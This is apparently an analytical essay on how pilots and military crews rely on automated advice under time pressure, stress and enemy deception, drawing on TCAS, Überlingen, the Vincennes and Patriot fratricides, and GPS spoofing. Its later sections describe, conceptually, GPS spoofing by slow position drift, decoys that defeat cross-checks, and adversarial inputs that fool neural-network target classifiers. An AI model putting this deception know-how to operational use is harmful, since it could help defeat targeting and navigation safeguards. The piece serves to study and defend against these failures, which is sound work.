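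It is more useful to count evidence as available only if the pilot could have used it before the decision was due, because the term "commission error" is meant to identify mistakes that cross-checking could prevent. Following the false label at 40 miles is then a commission error, but following the same label at 26 miles is not, because the pilot had no time to cross-check it.

Time pressure does not excuse every mistake. A pilot who spent all three checks on tracks that were almost certainly hostile used the time badly. The designer may also bear some responsibility, because a display that cut each check from 12 seconds to eight would let the pilot complete all five in 40 seconds.

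If people in an experiment follow more wrong advice when they have less time, they may be more biased, or they may be responding sensibly to a higher c. The error rate alone doesn't show which, as with missed failures in the complacency experiments.

### A civil command with seconds to act

Airline pilots face something similar when the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) issues a command. TCAS interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates the time until each one's closest approach. Above 20,000 feet, it announces "Traffic" 48 seconds before that point and issues a command, such as "Climb" or "Descend", at 35 seconds, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. Pilots are supposed to obey at once, without asking the controller.

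The international standard allows a pilot five seconds to start responding. According to *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), a normal response from level flight then takes another 3.1 seconds to reach the required 1,500 feet per minute. A pilot who meets the standard climbs about 710 feet in the 35 seconds, while one who first spends 12 seconds checking climbs about 410. Each second of checking reduces separation by 25 feet, and the check would be a poor one because a pilot can hardly tell whether a distant light is slightly above or slightly below. With c high and d low, there is a strong case for obeying without checking, as long as TCAS is rarely wrong.

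Even so, pilots often fail to comply. Michalski and Drozdowski of EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe, examined 1,176 commands lasting at least eight seconds. The commands came from a year of radar data covering nine million flight hours. They judged the responses in two ways. Under the strict method, they checked only whether the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed after eight seconds. Under the other, they took into account what was achievable after a five-second reaction.

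| Response after eight seconds | Strict method | Allowing for reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No response | Not counted separately | 9% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

The 34 per cent figure is mostly a product of the method. Many of these aircraft were climbing at over 2,100 feet per minute when told to level off. A pilot who reacted after five seconds and began levelling off at the normal rate would still have been climbing at about 650 feet per minute at eight seconds, and the strict method would have counted that as flying the wrong way. Most of the "opposite" responses were late or unfinished. Among commands to level off from a climb, their share fell from 42 per cent at eight seconds to 14 per cent at 16.

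Overall compliance was low even under the more generous method. Pilots fully followed only 85 of the 270 commands to climb or descend, or 31 per cent. These commands resemble tactical advice more closely than an order to level off, which the crew may have been about to do anyway. Radar delay gave pilots up to four extra seconds before the eight seconds began, although smoothing in the radar software may have hidden some prompt responses. *What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020), an earlier account of the same project, reports that pilots did not follow about half of the commands that strengthened or reversed a previous one, which are the most urgent commands TCAS gives.

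In the closest encounters, following a command to descend seemed to increase vertical separation. Crews who followed it cleared the other aircraft by an average of 393 feet, compared with 250 feet for those who did not respond. The averages come from five and nine cases, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

Under the generous method, airline crews followed 59 per cent of their TCAS commands, and crews in "military and other operations" followed 41 per cent. The second group received only 46 commands, and most military aircraft with TCAS are transports, so its figure is weak evidence about fighter pilots. Still, it doesn't support the idea that military training alone makes pilots obey promptly.

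### When the cross-check is the mistake

Radar data cannot show why a pilot did not comply. The *TCAS RA Survey*, another EUROCONTROL project, asked pilots and received 3,800 responses from 90 countries. Their reports indicate that pilots did not follow about 11 per cent of commands in the five years to 2017. That is far lower than the radar figures, probably in part because a pilot who responded weakly or a few seconds late would remember having obeyed.

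In 45 per cent of the cases that pilots reported, they had the other aircraft in sight or were already avoiding it. In another 15 per cent, the command ended before the pilot could respond, and in 11 per cent the aircraft was close to the ground. The survey's analysts accepted that about 38 per cent of the refusals might have been legitimate, but they did not accept visual contact as a good reason. FlightGlobal reported that the international pilots' association agrees that crews should always follow the command and never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The aircraft a pilot can see may not be the one that triggered the command, and the other crew may already be manoeuvring, assuming that both crews will obey.

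Visual contact can't be the whole explanation. Above 29,000 feet, where high closing speeds make it harder to spot another aircraft in time, pilots followed only four of 28 commands to climb, by the strict method. But the survey answers make it harder to apply the lessons of automation bias everywhere. Looking out of the window was the most common reason for responding wrongly to TCAS, even though it is the kind of independent cross-check that researchers urge on pilots who trust their automation too much.

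### Two instructions at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154M with 69 people on board and a DHL Boeing 757 with two pilots were both flying at 36,000 feet near Lake Constance, on crossing paths. One controller in Zurich was looking after the whole sector and had to keep moving between two workstations to deal with a late arrival. He noticed the conflict too late to guarantee the required separation. The timing comes from the FAA's account:

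| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces "Traffic" in both cockpits |
| 43 | The controller orders the Tupolev down to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order to descend |
| 22 | TCAS commands the 757 to descend faster |
| 13 | The 757's crew reports its TCAS descent to the controller |
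| 8 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Tupolev's crew had already started descending when the command to climb came. The copilot objected, "It says 'climb'", and the reply was that the controller "is guiding us down". The copilot repeated the objection five seconds before the collision, which killed all 71 people aboard the two aircraft.

The 757's captain disconnected the autopilot about two seconds after the command and reached the required rate of descent 12 seconds later, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigation bureau. That was slower than the standard, but he did what TCAS required, so the 757 descended along with the Tupolev. A coordinated command is safe only if the other crew obeys too. An AI assistant that divides targets among four pilots would have the same weakness. If one pilot overrides it, two may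 fire at the same aircraft and leave another unengaged.

Algorithm aversion probably had little to do with the Tupolev crew's choice of a person's judgment over a sound automated command, although the choice fits the definition. Each crew acted on its own training. The Tupolev crew's flight manual described the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional instrument, while the 757's operator had a clear rule that TCAS came first. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a "backup" to air traffic control, and the BFU found international rules incomplete and partly contradictory.

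The crew also had no good way to choose between TCAS and the controller in 36 seconds, in the dark. The controller did not know what TCAS had commanded, and he told them the traffic was at their two o'clock, to the right, when it was coming from the left. Aviation authorities needed to decide in advance which instruction should prevail, but in 2002 they had not done so consistently. A fighter pilot could face the same conflict if an assistant recommends one target and a human battle manager another.

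### Bad advice about ice

TCAS is rarely wrong, so its record gives little guidance on how to treat advice that is often wrong. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) tested such advice on 27 airline pilots. Each pilot flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator, and on 16 of them ice built up on either the wing or the tailplane. Either kind of ice can cause a stall, but the recoveries are largely opposite. Lowering the nose is right for a stalled wing but can make a tailplane stall worse.

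A study of an icing system compared three groups of nine pilots. One group had no aid, one had a status display that showed where the ice was, and one had a command display that recommended what to do. Both displays were right 70 per cent of the time. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), who worked with Sarter on the icing system, report that pilots stalled 30 per cent of the time without an aid, 18 per cent when they had an aid and it was right, and 89 per cent when it was wrong.

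At 70 per cent reliability, those rates imply that the aid did more harm than good. Pilots with the aid would have stalled about 39 per cent of the time (0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89), nine points more than pilots without it. To break even, the aid would have to be right about 83 per cent of the time. That threshold could be higher, since pilots might follow a more reliable aid even more readily when it was wrong. The calculation treats every stall as equally bad.

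When the aid was wrong, the command display harmed performance more than the status display did, especially in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues, discussing the same experiment, thought a command display might be better when a pilot has to respond immediately, even at the risk of an occasional wrong action.

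Both recommendations are reasonable, but the experiment supports the first more directly. It did not compare pilots who had plenty of time with pilots who had little, so the exception for urgent problems is a judgment about what would happen. That exception is probably right for commands that are almost always correct, like those of TCAS, but it would be a bad rule for the 70 per cent reliable icing aid, even when a stall is urgent.

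Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar pattern in a task closer to combat, a simulated command-and-control exercise in which eighteen people matched enemy targets with friendly units that could attack them. One kind of automation organised the information, and three others recommended engagements. Reliable automation made people faster. When the automation was right 80 per cent of the time, its errors reduced accuracy more if it recommended an action than if it only organised information. When it was right 60 per cent of the time, errors reduced accuracy with both kinds.

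The two experiments' results conflict on whether commands are always riskier than status reports. People may stop giving recommendations special weight once nearly half of them are wrong, but the tasks and participants differ too much to identify the threshold. The result at 80 per cent is more worrying, because no air force is likely to field an assistant that is wrong two times in five.

A display can also show the aid's current confidence level. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave 15 instructor pilots a continually updated confidence reading from an icing aid and told another 15 only its overall reliability. The pilots who saw the updated reading had significantly fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse a first response that wasn't working. Reversing a response also takes time, but less than diagnosing the problem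 from scratch.

An AI agent's estimate of its own chances is harder to use in a dogfight. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) describes a prototype display that shows pilots supervising an autonomous agent its estimated chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. The estimate changed several times a second, too fast for a person to follow, so the designers had to slow the display down. That makes the figure readable but slightly out of date, and the pilot may have only a few seconds to act. Pilots found a simpler indicator useful, which showed whether the agent assessed itself as attacking, defending or neither. Some wanted to see it only when the agent was on the defensive.

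### Does time pressure make people rely more on advice?

*Offloading Score*, a 2026 paper on AI use in programming, describes "robust evidence" that time pressure increases reliance on external tools and uses that evidence to validate a new measure of reliance. Its 40 participants built web applications with AI tools, half of them in one hour and half in four. A higher score in the one-hour group would be a reason to trust the measure. But the design assumes that time pressure increases reliance, so the study can't also test that assumption, and its one-hour limit is long by the standards of air combat.

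In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop and colleagues, 2023), people under time pressure over-relied more on advice that appeared before they had made their own decision than on other forms of assistance, and they decided faster with it. People without time pressure showed neither pattern. The effect of time pressure therefore depended on when the advice appeared.

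*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a more straightforward increase in reliance among 28 participants who assessed pathology images with AI help. An index of how far they moved towards the AI's answer rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it. The increase is statistically significant but small, and moving towards the AI's answer is a mistake only when that answer is worse than the person's own. People with more confidence in their unaided judgment moved slightly less, which is mildly encouraging for fighter pilots.

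In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2022), participants searched X-ray images of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds. Having less time made performance worse for people with no aid and for those who received the aid's advice before searching, but not for those who received it afterwards. In most conditions, people using the aid did worse than the aid would have done alone, so people in a hurry were often relying on it too little.

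These findings conflict less than they seem to, because haste can make people follow advice more often while they still override a good aid more than they should. Whether the extra reliance helps depends on how accurate the aid is compared with a rushed person, and most studies of reliance don't report both. None of the studies tested pilots in combat. Even the CAE study, which used an F-16 simulator, gave participants missions of up to 15 minutes.

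Withholding the advice until the person has looked seems to protect judgment under time pressure, but the pilot then has to look at every track first. With five tracks and 45 seconds, designers may have no practical option except to show the advice immediately, which seemed to encourage over-reliance.

### The quiet hours

All of this applies to only a small part of a sortie. A four-hour patrol with one two-minute engagement is more than 99 per cent quiet. The pilot cruises, refuels, manages the radio and watches displays that change little, much as an airline crew does. Checking the assistant's work then takes almost nothing away from other tasks, so the checking condition will usually favour it, and lack of time does not explain why a pilot seldom checks.

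Airline findings on monitoring should apply to the quiet phases of a mission with little change, though not equally to all of them. Complacency depends on competing tasks, so a pilot who is refuelling while directing two uncrewed wingmen is at more risk of it than one who is circling with nothing to do. The circling pilot's mind is more likely to wander.

Pilots can also save time in the fight by checking labels earlier, while it is quiet. At the same closing speed, starting at 60 miles instead of 40 gives the pilot another minute, enough for five more checks. Some of those checks will go out of date, since a track that was alone at 60 miles may have been joined by others at 30, but a label the pilot has already confirmed needs only a glance later.

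The change from quiet to urgent is itself dangerous, as the first minute of the Air France 447 emergency showed. The TCAS data hint at the same problem. Pilots in level flight followed only two of 38 commands to climb or descend, while pilots already climbing or descending the wrong way followed 25 of 81, even though the generous method of counting compliance required nearly the same change in vertical speed from both groups. Surprise in cruise could explain the gap, but so could the fact that some of the climbing and descending aircraft were about to level off anyway, which would have looked like compliance.

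### What to settle before the fight

Several of the remedies that airlines use, or that researchers have proposed for them, need more time than a fighter pilot has in those 45 seconds. Parts of them can be moved to the briefing room:

| Remedy in the cockpit | Obstacle in a fight | What planners can settle earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Compare advice with another source | About 12 seconds a track | Which tracks to check first, and which never to fire on unchecked |
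| Ask a colleague to confirm | No second pilot, and a busy radio | Whether the assistant or the battle manager prevails if they disagree |
| Read mode changes aloud | Nobody to confirm them | Which settings to fix before the fight |
| Read an explanation of the advice | Reading time | What a single confidence symbol means and when to act on it |
| Form a view before seeing the advice | A full look at every track | Practice in the simulator at judging tracks unaided |

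Planners can also decide which commands a pilot should obey at once, but a rule alone is not enough. Airline pilots already have one for TCAS commands, and the TCAS figures show that they often don't follow it. Training seems to help. In a simulator study, *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013), crews complied fully in 68 per cent of runs. A training programme improved compliance, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. The survey of airline pilots suggests that training works better when pilots get no warning that a command is coming.

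Another option is to let the automation fly the response. Airbus offers a function that helps crews follow TCAS commands through the autopilot or the flight director, which removes much of the reaction time. Pritchett and Fleming found that full compliance rose overall with an automatic response, but compliance fell sharply for commands to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Those commands look wrong to pilots, who may have taken over to stop the maneuver. A fighter pilot could likewise take over from an agent while it is dodging a missile in an unfamiliar way.

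A rule of immediate obedience also depends on an estimate of p made before take-off. For TCAS, that estimate rests on decades of use in the narrow task of keeping two aircraft vertically apart when both are trying to avoid a collision. A combat assistant has to answer broader questions and has a much shorter record. If a squadron adopts the rule and the estimate of p is too low, its pilots will all promptly make the same mistake.

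## How danger and deception change reliance on advice

A fighter pilot who follows bad advice may die, and an enemy may have caused the bad advice. Danger and deception usually occur together in combat, but they affect the checking condition, p × d × L > c, differently. Danger raises L, because a missed failure can kill the pilot. It can also raise c, if looking at a second display means looking away from a threat, and lower d, if a frightened pilot misreads that display. Deception raises p, and a good deception also lowers d, because it corrupts the information the pilot would have checked the advice against.

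A calm pilot would check more as danger increased, provided L grew faster than c, but it is much less clear what a frightened pilot would do.

### Stress in the laboratory

Researchers can't put volunteers in mortal danger, so they use substitutes. Some warn participants that they may receive an electric shock, then test their memory or ask them to make shoot-or-don't-shoot decisions. Others make participants perform in front of evaluators in a situation they can't control, which reliably raises the stress hormone cortisol. Most of these studies test judgment without a decision aid. For example, in *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity*, by Doroc, Yadav and Murawski, 42 students made worse decisions under stress, but they had no automated adviser. Few studies combine a real threat with a decision aid, so predictions about how frightened pilots would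 respond to AI advice have little evidence behind them.

The closest experiment used military participants but no physical threat. McGuire and Bernkopf (2023), in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*, tested 80 people at the US Naval Postgraduate School, 75 of them on active duty. Half went through the social stress test and half through a harmless version of it. Everyone then predicted the next number in a sequence of ones, twos and threes. They gave an answer, saw an AI's answer, and could change their own. One AI was right 90 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent, although the experimenters had described both as about 90 per cent reliable.

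McGuire and Bernkopf expected stress to make people rely more on the AIs. Cortisol and reported anxiety rose as intended, but stress had no overall effect on how often people switched to an AI's answer. The effect of stress on reliance on the better AI, reported in the abstract, comes from a separate analysis of the 63 men. Stress made men follow the better AI less if they did not know that correct answers earned money, but made no significant difference among those who knew.

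That drop in reliance was probably a mistake. Participants disagreed with the AIs 56 per cent of the time. If their wrong answers were evenly spread, this implies that their first answers were right about half the time. When they disagreed with the better AI, it would then have been right about nine times as often as they were, so they should nearly always have switched to its answer. This subgroup result needs to be replicated, but it doesn't support the idea that stress makes people rely more on a machine.

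The evidence from trust ratings is also mixed. Stressed participants reported more trust in both AIs, while *Scared to Trust?*, a study of automated driving, found that people who were more anxious when they first met the system trusted it less afterwards. People in the driving study may have been anxious about the unfamiliar machine itself, so the result may not apply to a pilot who fears a missile rather than the assistant.

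Stress also narrows attention, so people use fewer of the available cues. This could increase or reduce reliance on advice, depending on which cues they still use. The pilot of Air France 447 may have kept following the flight director while the stall warning sounded. Another pilot might focus on the threat outside and stop looking at the assistant.

### The Navy's command teams

Two disasters in the Persian Gulf led the US Navy to study decisions under stress in more realistic conditions. In 1987 the captain of USS Stark held fire on an approaching aircraft because he believed it was harmless, and it attacked, killing members of his crew. A year later the crew of USS Vincennes shot down an airliner that their captain believed was attacking. The resulting programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), had to reduce both kinds of mistake, and making crews quicker or slower to fire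 would have reduced one kind but increased the other.

*Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) describes the programme's baseline experiment. Six pairs of experienced officers, with one playing a ship's captain and the other the tactical action officer, worked through four simulated scenarios of about 25 minutes each. Each scenario contained 11 to 14 aircraft or ships that needed attention, many of them ambiguous. The teams made an average of 14 serious errors, defined as those that could lead to deaths or major political embarrassment, and carried out only half of the actions the rules of engagement required.

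Most of the errors were failures to act, such as not defending the ship when an aircraft was close enough to fire on it. Hutchins and colleagues attribute many of them to overloaded memory and attention. To notice that an aircraft was descending, for example, an officer had to remember its earlier altitude and subtract the new one, while doing the same for several other aircraft. The stress came from workload, time pressure and ambiguity, and nobody was in danger. The experiment had no calm comparison group, so it can't show how many of the errors stress caused.

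The programme then built a decision aid that plotted each aircraft's speed, course and altitude over time, marked the range of its weapons, and flagged missing data. *Implications of Decision Making Research for Decision Support and Displays* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1998) reports a test of the aid with eight expert teams. With the aid, teams identified more of the critical contacts early, took more defensive action against imminent threats, and spent less time asking each other what was going on.

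This is good evidence that a sound aid can help experienced crews under a heavy load. The experiment did not measure the harm from errors in the display, so it provides no evidence about what these crews would do with a bad aid. Because much of the aid was a status display, the result also provides little evidence about commands.

### Correct data on the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus A300, took off from Bandar Abbas. Civil and military aircraft shared the airfield. About seven minutes later, the ship's missiles hit the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed those minutes from the recordings of Aegis, the ship's combat system.

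The first mistake began with a machine reading that was probably correct but belonged to another aircraft. An operator selected the airliner on his screen and interrogated its transponder. The device listened for replies from a set distance, which did not move with the selected aircraft, and the operator left that distance set near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. The device picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground, and he announced that the approaching aircraft was an F-14 fighter. This resembles mode confusion, since the operator thought the device was following the aircraft when it was not.

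When the airliner came within about 15 miles, another operator began reporting that it was descending. It was still climbing, as it had been since take-off, and his own console would have shown that. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed the reports on without looking at the console in front of him. He later testified, "I had no reason to doubt them." The captain was concentrating on the gunboats, and the large screens he used could not display altitude as it changed. He decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat.

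Navy medical specialists suggested that the operator had unconsciously distorted the data to fit his belief that an F-14 was attacking. The investigators also suggested that he may have confused range with altitude. The range was falling, so anyone who mistook it for altitude would have thought the aircraft was diving. Stress could have contributed to either mistake, but the recordings cannot show what he was thinking.

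Kahn and colleagues describe the case as algorithm aversion, saying that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. The official investigation does not support this. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type and that people had to make that judgment, so the crew had no identification to reject. They had correct readings of the airliner's altitude and civil transponder code, but relied on each other's spoken reports instead of checking those readings. People usually worry about this kind of unchecked reliance when the advice comes from a machine.

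The reviewers disagreed about whether checking the altitude on the console would have saved the airliner. A glance would almost certainly have corrected the mistaken report of a rapid descent, but it might not have stopped the captain from firing. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought that report might have been pivotal. Crowe thought altitude alone was unlikely to have settled the decision, because even a climbing aircraft could have attacked from that distance.

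Crowe also pointed out that an attacker might use a civil code or fly in an airliner's corridor to pass as a civilian aircraft. The airliner was not deceiving anyone, but that possibility had weakened the evidence that should have protected it.

### A wrong label in Iraq

The Patriot air defence system produced the opposite failure during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Its software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Patriot crews fired on both aircraft, killing three airmen. Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the campaign, nine against real ballistic missiles and two (18 per cent) against friendly aircraft.

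Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, so the two fatal engagements amount to about one in 20,000 sorties. That rate might impress someone deciding whether to trust the system in general, but an operator looking at a "missile" label needed to know how often such labels were false. There were roughly 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile, so even if the software very rarely mistook aircraft for missiles, those mistakes could make up a large share of the "missile" labels.

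The procedure was largely automatic, and operators were trained to trust the software in a culture of "trusting the system without question". Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but according to Hawley, operators' training and tactics did not reflect this. Even a suspicious operator would have had no easy way to cross-check the system, because electronic identification of friendly aircraft worked poorly and batteries often had weak links to other units.

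Whether these were strictly commission errors depends on what each crew could have checked in time. The wider pattern was automation bias, although Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much. They did what the Army had trained them to do, and designers and commanders had made the important decisions years earlier.

The Vincennes crew was under fire when it neglected correct data from its machine. A Patriot crew that believed an anti-radiation missile was coming also had reason to fear for its life, but it accepted a false label from its machine. Danger therefore does not consistently increase or decrease reliance. Training, procedure and display layout explain the difference better, though two disasters are too few to show how often frightened crews make either mistake.

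The remedies also differ. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot operators to have more control over the system. The captain of the Vincennes already had full control but needed a screen that showed that the aircraft was climbing.

### Failures that somebody chooses

All of these errors could occur without enemy deception. In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Postol suggested that two similar Patriot radars tracking one aircraft could create a false missile track. If that guess is right, the failure came from how the radars were deployed, but an enemy who discovered such a weakness could try to exploit it.

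When engineers calculate that an airliner component fails once in a million flying hours, they assume that nobody chooses when it fails. Failures may still cluster, as when ice blocks several speed probes at once, but ice forms regardless of how busy the crew is. An opponent will save a new decoy or jamming technique for the moment when it does most damage, which raises p when L is highest.

The average then becomes misleading. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 labels. For 990 of them, on quiet patrols, the chance of error is one in 1,000 and an error causes 10 units of harm. For the other ten, in combat, the opponent raises the chance of error to three in ten, and an error causes 1,000 units. The assistant is right about 99.6 per cent of the time. Multiplying the expected number of errors by the harm an error would cause, averaged over all 1,000 labels, gives an expected harm of about 79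 units. The true figure is about 3,010, nearly 40 times as much, and almost all of it comes from the ten labels in combat.

Knowing that p has risen does not always make checking worthwhile. The table starts from the earlier decoy example and shows what a look at the infrared picture achieves if the opponent sends more decoys, and then fits them with heat sources that resemble an engine:

| | Few decoys | Many decoys | Many decoys with heat sources |
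|---|---|---|---|
| Share of labels that are false (p) | 5% | 25% | 25% |
| Chance that a look exposes a false label (d) | 60% | 60% | 10% |
| Chance that a look prevents a mistake (p × d) | 3% | 15% | 2.5% |
| False labels left after checking 100 | 2 | 10 | 22.5 |

With many crude decoys, looking at the infrared picture is worth five times as much as before. With the better decoys, it is worth slightly less than before, even though labels are false five times as often. A pilot who followed the checking condition might then rightly stop looking at the picture, but that would not make the label safe to act on. When no available check works, the pilot has to decide whether to fire on a label that has a one-in-four chance of being false.

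Agreement between machines can mislead in the same way. If four uncrewed wingmen each mislabelled 5 per cent of targets independently, all four would mislabel about one target in 160,000. If they share software and sensors, a decoy that fools one will probably fool them all, so their agreement adds almost no evidence beyond the first label. A cross-check helps against deception only if the opponent would need a different trick to defeat it.

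An assistant that uses a neural network adds another weakness. The network gives each class, such as "fighter" or "decoy", a score based on sensor data and picks the class with the highest score. An attacker with access to the network, or to a good imitation of it, can calculate small changes to the input that raise the score of a wrong class. A person might not notice these changes. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find such inputs because they rarely occur naturally. These attacks are harder in the air than on a computer, because the target's distance and angle from the sensor keep changing and the attacker may not know which version of the software is in use.

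A pilot's own experience is therefore a poor guide to p. After 500 labels in training, all correct, a pilot could reasonably conclude that the error rate is below about 0.6 per cent, but only for conditions like those in training. Pilots might adjust quickly once errors begin, but only to errors they find out about. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) describes an experiment in which an aid for identifying colours went from 100 to 50 per cent reliable for some participants and from 50 to 100 per cent for others. Participants depended on the aid more when it was more reliable, although their trust ratings did not differ between the groups.

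### False positions in civil airspace

Airline crews have also recently had to deal with deliberately false data. A satellite-navigation receiver works out its position from the arrival times of faint radio signals. Jamming drowns out these signals, and the crew usually gets a warning that satellite navigation has failed. Spoofing replaces them with counterfeits, so the receiver calculates a false position and may report it as valid. This makes a commission error more likely, in which the crew acts on the false position.

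Spoofing became a regular problem for airliners in the autumn of 2023, at first around Iraq, where one business jet almost strayed into Iranian airspace without clearance. OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and flight operators, estimated that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and about 1,500 a day that August. In 2025 countries around the Baltic told the UN's civil aviation agency that jamming and spoofing had affected almost 123,000 flights in their region in the first four months of the year, or roughly 1,000 a day.

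The false position affects other equipment. The moving map may show the aircraft many miles from its true location, the clock may jump, and the autopilot may turn the aircraft to rejoin a route it is already on. The terrain-warning system, which compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground, may sound a "pull up" warning when there is no high ground nearby. Some of these faults continue after the aircraft has left the area.

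Crews who expect spoofing can disconnect the satellite receiver from the navigation computer beforehand, then rely on radio beacons and on inertial sensors, which track the aircraft's movements without outside signals. They can also ask a controller for headings. Radio beacons are a good cross-check because a false satellite signal does not affect them. On some aircraft, however, the inertial system is corrected using the satellite position, so a false signal can make the inertial position wrong too.

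Spoofing can also trigger false terrain warnings, which can teach pilots to distrust a system that is usually right. At 35,000 feet a crew can safely ignore a warning to pull up, because no mountain is that high. But pilots who have heard many false warnings may hesitate over a real one near the ground, where they have only seconds to respond. Some crews switch the warnings off while crossing an affected area and then have to remember to switch them back on.

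The spoofing that airliners encounter is a fairly mild test of combat deception. Most of the interference seems to be aimed at drones and missiles, and airliners happen to be in range. Nobody times the false signals for when an airline crew is busiest, or changes them when the crew finds a workaround. Crews also know from warnings and other pilots' reports roughly where to expect interference. If spoofing still causes confusion under those conditions, a fighter pilot facing an opponent who adapts should expect worse confusion.

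### Pilots and machines that expect tricks

Fighter pilots train against jamming and decoys, and they know that an opponent wants them to believe something false. They may therefore reject a suspicious label sooner than an airline pilot would. In experiments, West Point cadets resisted wrong advice and Israeli personnel preferred human sources. Both results fit this expectation, but neither experiment involved an opponent trying to deceive the adviser.

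Distrust helps only if the pilot has some ability to tell true labels from false ones. Suppose a pilot rejects 60 per cent of false labels and 30 per cent of true ones. If one label in four is false, then out of 100 labels the pilot rejects 15 false ones and 22 or 23 true ones. That may be a good trade-off when acting on a false label could kill a friendly pilot, but a terrible one when the labels warn of missiles.

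An opponent can exploit suspicion too. A few easily produced false alarms early in a sortie might persuade a pilot to switch the assistant off before the real attack. A different kind of suspicion did harm aboard the Vincennes, whose captain had been told to expect an Iranian attack the weekend the ship shot down an Iranian airliner.

Software may resist some tricks better than people do, because fear does not affect it and it can compare every new reading with the last. If a satellite receiver shows that the aircraft has moved 60 miles in a second, a simple rule can reject the position before the pilot sees it. A spoofer can defeat that rule by moving the false position slowly. A drift of ten metres per second is hard to distinguish from normal error at first, but it puts the position six kilometres out after ten minutes. Software that also compares the satellite position with inertial data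 could catch the drift earlier, unless the false signals have corrupted both.

Different things also deceive people and machines. A person may wrongly see an attack because an intelligence briefing predicted one, while a classifier may mistake a drone for a fighter because of a feature in the radar return that no person would notice. If a decoy fooled each of them three times in ten, independently, it would fool both only about nine times in 100. The pilot adds this protection only by judging the sensor picture without being swayed by the classifier's label.

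Training could prepare pilots for an enemy who chooses when to deceive the assistant, as well as for failure in general. Pilots who train with an assistant that fails at random learn that it can be wrong, but not when to be most careful. An instructor playing the enemy could feed the assistant false tracks just as a pilot is about to fire, or corrupt the infrared picture and the radar at the same time. The instructor would need to keep changing the method, because pilots who learned to recognise one trick might trust the assistant more when that trick was absent.
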